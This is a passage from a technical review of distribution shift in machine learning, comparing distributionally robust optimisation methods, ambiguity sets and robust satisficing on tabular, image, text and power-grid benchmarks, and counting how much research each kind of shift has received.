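The 2023 version of WhyShift gives details for seven source-target pairs, most of them from the US census. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year or has public health insurance, whether a taxi ride will take more than 30 minutes, and whether a road accident is severe. The last column shows how closely accuracy in the target follows accuracy in the source across 22 methods with 200 configurations each. A value of 1 means all the results lie on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

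| Task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Part due to conditional shift | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
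| Health insurance | New York in 2010, in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger people, mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift themselves by resampling data on Californians, because hardly any of the natural shifts came mainly from the inputs. They also examined 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 points. In one place in their 2023 paper, they report that conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of these pairs, and in another that it accounted for over half of the loss in 87%.

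Neither figure is an estimate of how often conditional shift occurs in general. The pairs come from economic and traffic data, nearly all of it American, and the count excludes pairs where accuracy fell only a little. The tasks also make conditional shift likely. For example, the income threshold is $50,000 everywhere, although wages for the same job differ between states.

Even so, the result casts doubt on some older tests of robustness. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five widely used data sets, including COMPAS, and tested them on the smallest. They compared each model's error with that of the best model for the smallest group. If the errors are 30% and 20%, for instance, the relative regret is 50%. The regret was small in all five data sets, so P(Y|X) was nearly the same for both groups. A method can therefore do well on these data sets even if it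 cannot cope with conditional shift.

### From California to Puerto Rico

To find where the conditional shift in Puerto Rico occurred, Liu and colleagues fitted a model to each place, using the shared distribution of inputs. They then trained a small decision tree to find the people on whom the two models disagreed most. The tree identified college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

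Many of these jobs require good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The data set did not include how well each person spoke English, but the census survey had asked. Adding the answers made all 22 methods more accurate in Puerto Rico and cut the loss to 2.1 points. Adding labelled examples from Puerto Rico also helped, and 250 people from the group that the tree had identified raised accuracy more than 250 chosen at random.

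The English feature did not significantly improve the results in South Dakota, where the California model lost 9.9 points and conditional shift accounted for 65% of the loss. A missing variable that explains one shift may not explain another.

An f-divergence ball could in principle contain much of the Puerto Rican shift, because giving more weight to Californians who speak little English might change P(Y|X) in roughly the right way. But the worst case is the reweighting with the highest loss, which need not be this one.

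### What the adversary chooses instead

A small example shows how far the worst case can be from a plausible shift. Suppose a model predicts a high income for people with profile A and a low income for people with profile B. Each profile makes up half of the data, and the model is right for 80% of each. The second row of the table describes an imaginary poorer region, and the third gives the worst case in a KL ball with a radius of about 0.22:

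| Distribution | High incomes among A | High incomes among B | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Poorer region | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Worst case | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The poorer region lies well inside the ball, at a divergence of 0.07. Incomes there are lower for both profiles, as one would expect in a weaker economy. In the worst-case distribution, A is instead poorer and B richer, because errors in either direction raise the loss. A person's profile then no longer gives any information about income.

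Using the census data, Namkoong compared accuracy on the worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained on California with the accuracy of logistic regression models trained on individual states. Accuracy on the worst-case distribution was low even for California, and he concludes that this distribution does not match the real targets. *Week 2* (2025), a lecture on his website, also calls the worst case for the income task too conservative.

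Namkoong also tested whether the worst case is useful as training data. If it resembled the states where people will use the model, a model trained on it should do well there. He trained tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball, and their accuracy in the target states fell a lot. The example suggests that this happened because the inputs in the worst-case distribution carry little information about the labels, so no model can learn much from it.

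### Model class, tuning and the choice of set

In the 2023 tests, DRO did about as well as its competitors in three of the seven settings and worse in the other four. Conditional shift accounts for 82% of the loss from Mississippi to Hawaii, 100% from New York to Bogotá, and 0% from younger to older people, the three settings where DRO kept up. The type of shift therefore does not predict where DRO will do well.

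The comparison was not entirely fair to DRO, because all the DRO methods used neural networks, while many of the competing methods used tree ensembles, which are usually better on tabular data. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate methods on the target in six of the seven settings. But they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as the other methods did, so they probably did better on the target because they fitted the source better.

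Namkoong later separated these factors in an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The models differed in their class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the distance and radius of the ambiguity set, and the method for choosing settings. Model class had by far the largest effect. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent, and a set that helped predict health insurance did not necessarily help predict income.

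Performance also depended on tuning. For the move to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues chose the settings on Californian data by average accuracy, by the accuracy of the worst subgroup, or by the smallest difference between subgroups. All three gave similar results. When they used labelled data from Puerto Rico instead, both DRO and the tree ensembles improved substantially. Similarly, in Hanselle and colleagues' tests on corrupted images, Wasserstein DRO did much better after tuning on the right kind of corruption. Part of DRO's poor record may therefore come from a badly chosen radius, but a user who has the data to choose a better one can also train on those data directly.

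### Accuracy in the worst state

DRO is designed for the worst case, so average accuracy is an odd way to judge it. An agency that uses one model in every state might accept lower average accuracy for better results in the state where the model does worst. On the health insurance task, DRO with a KL ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states. Tree ensembles trained on its worst-case distribution also did better in the worst state, although their overall accuracy dropped a lot.

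Namkoong compared the methods by their accuracy in the worst state, on both the insurance and income tasks, and calls DRO unreliable by this measure too. The worst of 50 real states is a much milder test than the worst distribution in the ball. A model can give up accuracy to guard against that distribution without doing any better in the worst state.

These results count against the practical assumption that a model with a smaller bound on its worst-case loss will also have a lower loss on the shifts people encounter. They don't contradict the guarantee, which would hold even if every real state were far from the worst case.

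### Other evidence from tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) tested group DRO, a DRO method for label shift and many other methods on 15 tasks from fields such as finance, education and health care. Robust methods could reduce the gap between source and target accuracy, but they also lowered source accuracy. A smaller gap is not always an improvement. For example, a model that falls from 78% on the source to 74% on the target would have a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 75%, but it would be less accurate on both.

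Across TableShift's tasks, target accuracy increased roughly linearly with source accuracy, while in WhyShift this relation was weak under strong conditional shift. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues deliberately selected WhyShift's source-target pairs to cover a wide range of conditional shifts. In TableShift, the gap between source and target accuracy was also closely related to changes in label proportions. The shifts were not necessarily pure label shifts, though, because P(X|Y) can change at the same time.

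Methods based on causal reasoning have had similar trouble. They assume that the relation between a label and its direct causes stays the same across domains. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) examined many tabular data sets and found no practical way to use these methods to improve accuracy in new domains. Its explanation is that real tables are unlikely to record all the relevant causes, as the theory requires.

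*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also describes DRO as ineffective on real tabular shifts, but it cites earlier work for this, so it is not independent evidence. Its own method uses a language model to represent each row, to try to supply some of the missing background knowledge, and then adapts the classifier with labelled examples from the target.

### Natural shifts in photographs

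Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be rarer in images, because people usually label a picture by looking at it, so the pixels contain the information they need. *Week 2* contrasts photographs of dogs, which have the same label in any city, with rents. A one-bedroom flat costs $3,075 a month in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so a table that omits the city can list identical flats with very different rents.

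In 2019, Recht and co-authors collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, although nobody had altered the pictures to mislead them. Classifiers that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too.

A year later, Taori and co-authors examined whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained ones, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial attacks, and others used new, unaltered pictures. More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers asked whether a model did better on the new pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Models that were robust to synthetic changes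 often did little or no better than predicted. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception. It helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap between the standard test pictures and the new ones.

This makes sense for adversarial training, because the norm balls it uses are too small to contain new photographs of the same objects. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If an adversarially trained model does no better on new photographs than that accuracy predicts, it will probably be less accurate on them than an ordinary model.

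Later image models trained on far larger web collections have made the second finding more important. Namkoong summarised in 2024 that larger training data had provided robustness to natural shifts in images and that algorithms had not. *Week 2* adds that more data helps only if it is the right data. Web images are cheap, but medical records and traffic recordings are expensive, and a hospital cannot collect next year's patient data in advance.

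The contrast between tables and images also has exceptions. A photograph of a skin lesion may not contain everything that determines a biopsy result, so P(Y|X) can change between clinics. Conditional shift can also arise in a network's learned features. If the features omit something relevant, their relation to the label can change even when the full image's relation to the label does not. Cai and colleagues studied satellite images of buildings and land use, where a popular method for aligning features across domains did no better than ERM. Their decomposition can use learned features in place of the image.

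Text can omit relevant facts in the same way. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide shifts in language data into an observable and an unobservable part. They argue that established methods deal only with the observable part, and that the omitted variables can distort both the training and the evaluation of a language model.

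## Can an ambiguity set be learned from data or built from knowledge of the shift?

The worst case in a standard ball seldom looks like a real shift, so researchers have tried to build sets whose worst case could plausibly occur. To do this, they draw on a model of the data, the geometry of the data, past changes of environment or a theory of how the data arise. The guarantee still covers only the distributions in the set, so researchers need a reason to believe that the next shift will produce one of them.

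### A language model as the adversary

Text has no standard measure of how similar two sentences are, let alone two collections of sentences, as Michel (2021) points out in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*. But a language model assigns a probability to every sentence. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used one as the adversary. Its parameters ψ define a distribution q_ψ over sentences and their labels, and the ambiguity set contains every such distribution within a KL limit κ:

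> minimise over θ: the maximum, over all ψ with KL(q_ψ, P) ≤ κ, of the expected loss under q_ψ

In an ordinary KL ball, the adversary can weight each sentence separately. If a language model sets the weights instead, all its probabilities come from the same parameters, so a change that gives one sentence more weight will usually give similar sentences more weight too, without anyone having to specify groups of sentences.

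The classifier trains on the real examples, and the method multiplies the loss on each by q_ψ(x, y)/q₀(x, y), where q₀ is the language model fitted to the original data. The classifier doesn't train on sentences that the language model generates, because a poor adversary could then fill the training data with nonsense. So although the method uses a generative model, it only prepares the classifier for reweightings of the training data.

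The adversary was much harder to train than the classifier. Drawing sentences from the language model and making those with high losses more likely gives gradient estimates that vary so much that training becomes unstable. Moving a language model back inside the KL ball after each step is also a hard optimisation problem. Michel and colleagues therefore replaced the limit on divergence with a penalty weighted by τ. The ideal adversary, q\*, is then roughly the exponential reweighting from the KL ball, with τ in place of λ.

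The language model should be as close to q\* as possible. Measuring closeness by KL(q_ψ, q\*) requires an average over sentences sampled from the language model, which changes at every step. They minimised KL(q\*, q_ψ) instead, because it requires only an average over the training data with known weights. The adversary's task then becomes ordinary language modelling, with each training example weighted in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). They call the swap "a rather crude approximation", since the language model that minimises one divergence may not minimise the other.

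They tested these changes on a problem small enough to solve without them. It had 10,000 points from two domains, one fifty times as common as the other, with different boundaries between the classes. ERM had an accuracy of 49.8% on the worse domain. The original game, with no KL limit, diverged. Adding an approximate limit gave an accuracy of 58.4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 9.3 points. With the penalty and the swap, accuracy was 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

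### From sentences to likelihood ratios

The classifier only uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so the language model is unnecessary. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, trained a network to output that ratio directly. The network can have the same architecture as the classifier, so the method also works for images. The weights have to average 1, or the adversary could raise the loss by making every weight larger. Enforcing this over the whole data set would be slow, so they rescale the weights within each batch. With a batch of one example, the weight is always 1 and the method reduces to ERM, but common batch sizes worked well.

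The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. In the film reviews, the researchers put "so," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones, which makes the classifier likely to rely on it. The tweets have labels such as "hateful" or "normal", and each group combines a label with a variety of English, which an automatic classifier identified.

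| Method | Film reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 / 95.1 | 53.2 / 69.4 | 19.6 / 81.6 |
| KL ball | 28.1 / 92.5 | 54.1 / 70.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 |
| Language-model adversary | 35.0 / 84.2 | 69.1 / 69.7 | 30.3 / 79.9 |
| Ratio adversary | 50.7 / 86.6 | not reported | 53.5 / 76.6 |
| Group DRO, groups known | 67.7 / 77.9 | 74.5 / 65.8 | 55.2 / 72.4 |

On the larger set of tweets, the ratio adversary nearly matches group DRO without using the group labels. The gains on images are smaller. On Waterbirds, the ratio adversary's worst-group accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 72.2% for a KL ball and 85.6% for group DRO. On CelebA, it was 55.8%, compared with 43.3% for the KL ball and 89.2% for group DRO.

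The choice of when to stop training matters about as much as the adversary. On the film reviews, stopping the language-model method at the best average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 0% on validation data. Michel and colleagues instead saved the adversaries from different points in training and chose the model that did best against the adversary that was hardest for it, which gave 32%. Using group labels to decide when to stop gave 51%. On the larger set of tweets, even ERM reached 34.1% when group labels determined the stopping point and settings, more than the language-model adversary achieved without group labels.

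In all these tests, the difficult group was present in the training data, so some reweighting of that data was certain to produce it. The results are therefore good evidence for the method under subpopulation shift. For other shifts, Michel and colleagues state that some model must do well on both the test distribution and the whole ambiguity set. They add that this often requires P(Y|X) to stay the same, which excludes most of the shifts that Liu and colleagues found in tabular data.

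### Generators that produce new data

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* goes beyond reweighting by using a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, as the adversary. The ambiguity set contains every distribution the diffusion model can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data (roughly, its error in removing added noise) stays within a limit ε. The algorithm tunes the diffusion model towards data on which the predictor does badly, then trains the predictor on that model's output. Whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds ε, the algorithm increases the penalty for exceeding it.

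The budget limits KL(P, Q), while an ordinary KL ball limits KL(Q, P). KL(P, Q) can stay small when Q contains points outside the support of P, which an ordinary KL ball excludes. But it hardly restricts what those new points are. If Q consists of 90% old data and 10% new points, KL(P, Q) is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, whether the new points are realistic or absurd. Their plausibility depends on what the generator has learned.

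The main test used hourly power-grid records. The researchers trained a forecasting model on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on 14 other data sets, from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The mean squared error averaged 0.045 with ordinary training, 0.034 with a Wasserstein ball, 0.029 with a KL ball and 0.016 with the generative set. Adding data from an ordinary diffusion model, with no adversary, reduced the error to 0.027, so much of the gain may come from having more varied data.

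These results also show that distance from the training data can be a poor guide to difficulty. The Queensland data from 2021 were further from the training data than those from 2023 (Wasserstein distances of 0.31 and 0.20), but every method had a smaller error on the 2021 data.

The paper's theory requires the generator to be able to produce a distribution within a Wasserstein distance Γ of every possible test distribution. Nobody can calculate Γ without knowing those test distributions, so for a new grid it is an assumption that the generator comes this close. The 14 data sets are evidence that the method can work on real shifts, but they don't show how large Γ would be elsewhere.

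A later comparison, in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026), was much less favourable. The paper's method works with any generator that can supply samples, even if its internal workings are hidden. The ambiguity set is built around the generator's predictions for the present situation, such as tomorrow's demand given the last ten days of sales. A second generator acts as the adversary, and its output must stay close to the first generator's. Closeness is measured by the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that can be estimated from samples.

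They tested this on real sales of 20 retail products and on a simulated robot crossing a space among pedestrians. A published generator, SocialGAN, predicted where the pedestrians would walk, and they used the recorded paths to check whether the robot would have hit anyone.

| Ambiguity set | Average cost of retail orders | Collisions in 200 tasks | Goals reached in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,230 | 22 | 200 |
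| KL ball | 1,459 | 14 | 200 |
| Wasserstein ball | 1,213 | 34 | 142 |
| Generator with reconstruction budget | 1,712 | not tested | not tested |
| Generator with Sinkhorn limit | 1,203 | 11 | 195 |

The reconstruction-budget method, which had done very well on power grids, ordered a third more stock than the non-robust policy and cost 39% more. The new method saved only 2%. The new method did better on artificial data with rare surges in demand, where it reduced the excess cost over the best possible policy by 60%.

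The robot results are stronger evidence for learned structure. The Wasserstein adversary can bend each predicted path freely, even into ones no pedestrian would take, and the robot then makes strange detours that are no safer. Paths from a generator are more realistic. However, the researchers selected tasks in which a straight route already had a high predicted risk of collision, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary crossings.

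Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected loss can change only by a limited amount if the adversary's output stays within the radius, but they don't prove that real demand stays within it. For the retail test, they adapted the radius using costs on past days. Those costs are evidence about how wrong the generator has been, but a new competitor could make it wrong in a different way.

### Limiting where probability can move

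One can also use the shape of the data to restrict an ordinary distance, without training a generator. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* replaces the usual Wasserstein distance with a version in which probability moves only between data points, along a graph that links similar ones. A reviewer of that paper, in a report reprinted in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), explains that common sets are so flexible that their worst cases may be implausible, and that the graph keeps those cases within the region where the data lie.

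Measuring distance along a graph of examples makes sense if two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along any chain of realistic examples. The adversary's changes are then measured along the whole chain. But the adversary can't produce data unlike any in the sample, so images from a new scanner remain outside the ambiguity set. The graph also depends on a prior judgement of which examples are similar, so for X-rays it has some of the same problems as pixel distance.

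*Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) treats the way movement is measured as more important than the radius. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. Suppose we have two uncorrelated measurements, with variances of 4 and 3, and can keep only one. Dropping the second gives a root-mean-square error of 1.73, and dropping the first gives 2, so PCA keeps the first. If movement in either measurement counts equally towards the radius, a Wasserstein adversary with radius r (measured by root-mean-square movement) can add r to either error, so the ranking is the same for every r.

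Suppose the second measurement can move twice as far for the same cost. The worst-case error is then 1.73 + 2r if we drop the second and 2 + r if we drop the first. At r = 0.5 these are 2.73 and 2.5, so the robust choice is to drop the first and keep the second. The paper estimates such costs from the data instead of leaving them to the user. This is sensible if the directions that are uncertain in the sample are also the ones that will change later, but we cannot confirm that from a single sample.

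### Using several environments

Data from several hospitals or years contain direct evidence of how P(Y|X) changes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) estimates P(Y|X) separately for each source and lets the adversary choose any mixture of the estimates. The method also uses unlabelled inputs from the target. Because these may be few and unrepresentative, it lets each one move a short distance in a network's feature space.

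Suppose patients with certain symptoms have a 20% risk of a disease in hospital A and a 50% risk in hospital B. The ambiguity set then contains every risk from 20% to 50%, but not 60%. The mixture of the two hospitals must also be the same for all patients. If patients with other symptoms have a 40% risk in A and a 10% risk in B, the set contains no hospital where both groups have a 40% risk. This set allows a much narrower form of conditional shift than an f-divergence ball does, and every member lies between the observed hospitals.

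The experiments didn't test this idea with real environments, though. In each one, Kim and colleagues drew ten random subsamples from a single source, each a fifth of its size, and treated them as separate sources. They argue that some subsamples may resemble a particular subpopulation. But in the Waterbirds source data, 184 of 4,739 images show landbirds on water, so a subsample of about 948 images will usually contain between 25 and 49 of them, and the ten subsamples will be nearly the same.

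The method still beat the alternatives by a wide margin. The table shows percentage accuracy on the target, which in each case is a minority group that the researchers removed from the source data. The last column gives results when they chose the settings without labelled target data.

| Data set | ERM | Mixture set | Mixture set, no target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 48.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
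| CelebA (blond men) | 35.5 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| Coloured MNIST (digits in misleading colours) | 0.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

These figures should be read with some caution, because each target contains only one label. A classifier that called every bird a waterbird would have an accuracy of 100% on the first target. The tests on digits don't have this problem. With ten unlabelled target images per digit, a model trained on photographed house numbers recognised 87.0% of handwritten digits, compared with 59.6% for ERM. Combining the method with an existing adaptation technique raised this to 91.3%, but the combination reached only 85.1% when it was tuned without target labels.

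Coloured MNIST is probably a case where the ambiguity set does not contain the target distribution. Colour is correlated with the label throughout the source data, so all ten estimates are likely to rely on it, and so does any mixture of them. Group DRO reached 73.1% when its training data included labelled examples from the target.

Real past environments could provide better evidence, at least about the size of a shift. Suppose a hospital group has measured nine past moves to new sites on one fixed scale, and the next move arises in the same way as the others. The next shift is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a 10% chance of being the largest, and a radius equal to the largest past shift will cover it with 90% probability. For 99%, the group would need 99 past moves. This method sets the radius from data, but it still relies on the assumption that the next move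 will arise in the same way as the past ones.

### Letting only some variables change

Comparing source and target can also reveal which variables have shifted, and the user can then restrict the adversary to changing those. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the enlarged WhyShift study, includes a case study in which the adversary could change only selected variables. The results varied greatly depending on which variables were selected.

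A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose two inputs both equal the outcome exactly in training, and a linear model predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the two. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. In the target, the first input is always 1 too high, so the error equals the weight on that input. For a small Wasserstein radius and an absolute-error loss, the model depends on what the adversary can move:

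| Inputs the adversary can move | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both, at equal cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DRO removes the error completely when the selection is right, but a wrong selection makes it shift all the weight to the input that is about to fail, and it then does worse than with no selection. A user who has seen data from the target can choose well for that target, but the next target may differ in another variable. For example, command of English explained most of the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico and hardly any of it in South Dakota.

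### Naming the mechanism that changes

A causal model describes the data as produced by separate mechanisms, such as how a disease causes symptoms and how doctors decide whom to test. The user can then let one mechanism change while holding the others fixed. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* describes such changes with a few parameters.

Suppose 30% of patients are ill, and doctors order a certain test for 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Model 1 predicts illness whenever a doctor has ordered the test, and has an error of 13%. Model 2 uses only symptoms and has an error of 20%. In other hospitals, doctors might test 60% to 90% of the ill and 5% to 30% of the healthy. Model 1's worst error over these ranges is 33%, while model 2's remains 20%, so DRO selects model 2.

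This is a conditional shift. In the worst case, the probability that a tested patient is ill falls from 77% to 46%. Yet the ambiguity set needs only two numbers, and every distribution in it describes something that doctors could do. The ranges can come from evidence, such as a survey of testing rates in other hospitals. The guarantee assumes that nothing else changes. If the disease also looks different in the new hospital, the guarantee does not apply and model 2 can fail as well.

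### Fixing an acceptable loss instead of a set

All these methods need to draw a boundary around the possible shifts. Robust satisficing, which Long and co-authors proposed in 2023, has no such boundary. The user chooses an acceptable loss τ, and the method looks for the model whose loss exceeds τ as slowly as possible as the distribution moves away from the training sample:

> minimise k ≥ 0 over θ and k, subject to E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] ≤ τ + k·W(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q

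Here P̂ is the distribution of the training sample, W is the Wasserstein distance, and k is called the fragility. Raising τ allows a lower k, so the user accepts a higher loss when there is no shift in exchange for a loss that rises more slowly when there is one.

In their August 2026 comparison of satisficing with DRO, Li and colleagues give an example in which the two behave quite differently. The decision x is a number between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − x·z|, and z is always 1 in training. ERM and DRO with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1. Satisficing with an acceptable loss of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4, with a fragility of 0.4.

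| Value of z after training | Loss of ERM and DRO | Loss of satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

Satisficing performs far better after a large upward shift, but worse after a downward shift or no shift, so the choice of method depends on what the user knows about the shift.

If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the theory favours DRO. Setting the radius to the known size ensures that the ambiguity set contains the test distribution, so the part of DRO's error bound that depends on the test distribution's distance from the set is zero. The corresponding part for satisficing is k times the size of the shift. In the simulation with two products, Li and colleagues moved average demand in 500 random directions. DRO generally had a lower loss than satisficing, which did worse than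 ERM overall.

If the user knows the direction but has to guess the size, satisficing can be better, and the theory favours it when the guess is well below the truth. Let L be the steepest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The bound for satisficing is lower, apart from sampling error, if

> assumed size / true size ≤ 1 − k/L

With k = 0.4 and L = 1, the assumed shift can be at most 60% of the true one. If the assumed shift is equal to the true one or larger, the theory does not show which method is better. DRO then covers the true shift, but it also protects against the worst direction, which the user already knows does not matter.

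The simulations mostly agreed with this. When demand rose mainly for the product with the higher shortage cost, satisficing could beat DRO if the assumed rise was much too small, and DRO did better once the assumed rise was too large. In the network of ten shops, satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the assumed rise was too large, because it avoided DRO's heavy overstocking. When early orders cost 20 per unit, against 30 for emergency orders, DRO was more cautious and could cost less. So even with the same knowledge of the shift, the better method depended on costs, which are separate from the demand distribution.

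The satisficing guarantee holds for every distribution, but the loss it allows grows with the distance, so a user who wants a useful limit still has to assume that the next shift will be small on the chosen scale. The choice of scale matters as much as it does for a Wasserstein ball. For example, the new scanner's brighter X-rays are so far from the old ones in pixel distance that the guarantee allows almost any loss unless k is tiny.

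## Why has research concentrated on the special cases?

Studying adversarial examples or label shift requires much less knowledge of the future than studying general shift does, so one might expect researchers to favour them. Published paper counts support this expectation for adversarial examples but not for label shift.

### What researchers have worked on

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a list of all papers on adversarial examples. His reading guide, last updated in November 2019, put its length at more than 1,000 (Carlini, 2018). According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A group at Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on the old entries, and had added another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, about eight a day. Many of these deal with poisoned training data or with jailbreaks, which are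 prompts that get round a language model's safeguards, so the total covers more than slightly altered inputs.

In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) searched for work on robustness published between January 2012 and July 2021. They found only 53 studies of non-adversarial changes such as noise, blur and bad weather. Nearly half of the studies they excluded were about adversarial robustness alone, although none of their search terms mentioned attacks.

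Research on text has a different emphasis. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 language-processing papers that mention generalisation in the title or abstract, and the vast majority studied covariate shift. The review uses "label shift" to mean a change in P(Y|X), which is called conditional shift here, and it has no separate category for a change in label shares alone. Its search terms probably also missed many adversarial papers. A later version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments.

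There is less research on both distribution shift and adversarial attacks for tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* says that shift in such data has received little attention. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found just 53 publications on attacks, with numbers rising from 2018 to 2021 and then levelling off.

In their paper on label shift, Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial robustness had been widely studied but that its application to label shift was "much less explored". The closest earlier methods had dealt with ten groups or fewer. Liu and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their study, describe a heavy focus on covariate shift in machine learning generally. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' statement, which is only about worst-case methods. Zhang and colleagues also list many papers on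 label shift outside DRO, which either assume the new label shares or estimate them from unlabelled data.

Label shift dominates quantification, the small field that estimates the share of each label in a dataset. González and colleagues knew of no quantification method designed for conditional shift. But label shift is less prominent elsewhere. For example, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) organises its survey around covariate shift and the appearance of new classes.

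The claim that research has concentrated on adversarial examples and label shift is half right. It holds for adversarial examples in robustness research as a whole, with the best evidence coming from computer vision between 2012 and 2021. The second most studied case appears to be covariate shift, not label shift. The claim is harder to judge for DRO because none of these counts separates DRO papers by type of shift, and much of DRO theory is about sampling error.

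### How the cases compare

The table compares five kinds of shift on four features that make a problem easier to study:

| Kind of shift | Can one write the set down briefly? | Can one solve the inner maximisation? | Is the correct label known after the shift? | Is there an agreed test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes, with a norm and a limit | Only approximately for most neural networks | Usually, if the changes are small | Yes, RobustBench for images |
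| Label shift | Yes, with a range of label shares | Yes | Yes, if P(X\|Y) stays fixed | Partly, by resampling existing data |
| Named groups | Yes, once someone has named them | Yes, by finding the worst group | Yes, if each group stays the same | Yes, on a few data sets such as Waterbirds |
| Covariate shift | Only with a rule for which inputs may become more common | Sometimes, but most inputs have only one label to estimate the loss from | Yes, for inputs that training covered | Several, but they often mix in other shifts |
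| General shift | No | Not until someone chooses a set | No | No, each benchmark has its own shifts |

General shift lacks all four features, which helps explain why so few people approach it by writing down an ambiguity set. But the table is a poor guide to how much work each of the other cases has attracted. Adversarial examples have attracted far more papers than label shift, even though label shift has a simpler inner maximisation.

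### Reasons for the focus

Namkoong blames the choice of ambiguity sets on mathematical convenience, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* says the focus on covariate shift is partly to be expected because current techniques handle it more easily. Drenkow and colleagues point out that adversarial research has precise definitions, such as a limit on the norm of a change, while the 53 other studies largely lacked formal ones. Having a precise definition may matter more than being able to solve the problem, since researchers can agree on what counts as the worst change to an input even though they often cannot find it.

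They also mention identifiability, meaning whether the available data can determine the right answer. González and colleagues call conditional shift the hardest type and write that "there is no possibility of behaving robustly to arbitrary changes" in the relation between inputs and labels. According to the NLP review, if the same sentence has one label in training and another in the test, it is unclear what a good model should do. Researchers therefore tend to treat such a shift as an obstacle to remove before testing.

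Part of this difficulty may be temporary. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a measure of conditional shift that remains well defined when the training and test inputs don't overlap, and shows how to estimate it from samples. This helps describe a shift that has already happened, but it doesn't identify which shift will happen next.

Demand from security is a plausible reason for the focus on adversarial examples, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reports that 36% of the studies it covers are in cybersecurity, and calls this unsurprising because attackers are the field's main concern. Security demand therefore explains part of the interest in attacks on tabular data, but less of the work on tiny changes to photographs of horses and trucks. Drenkow and colleagues argue that natural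 corruptions are more likely to occur than attacks and pose an equally serious threat. If so, practical demand alone should have produced more research on them.

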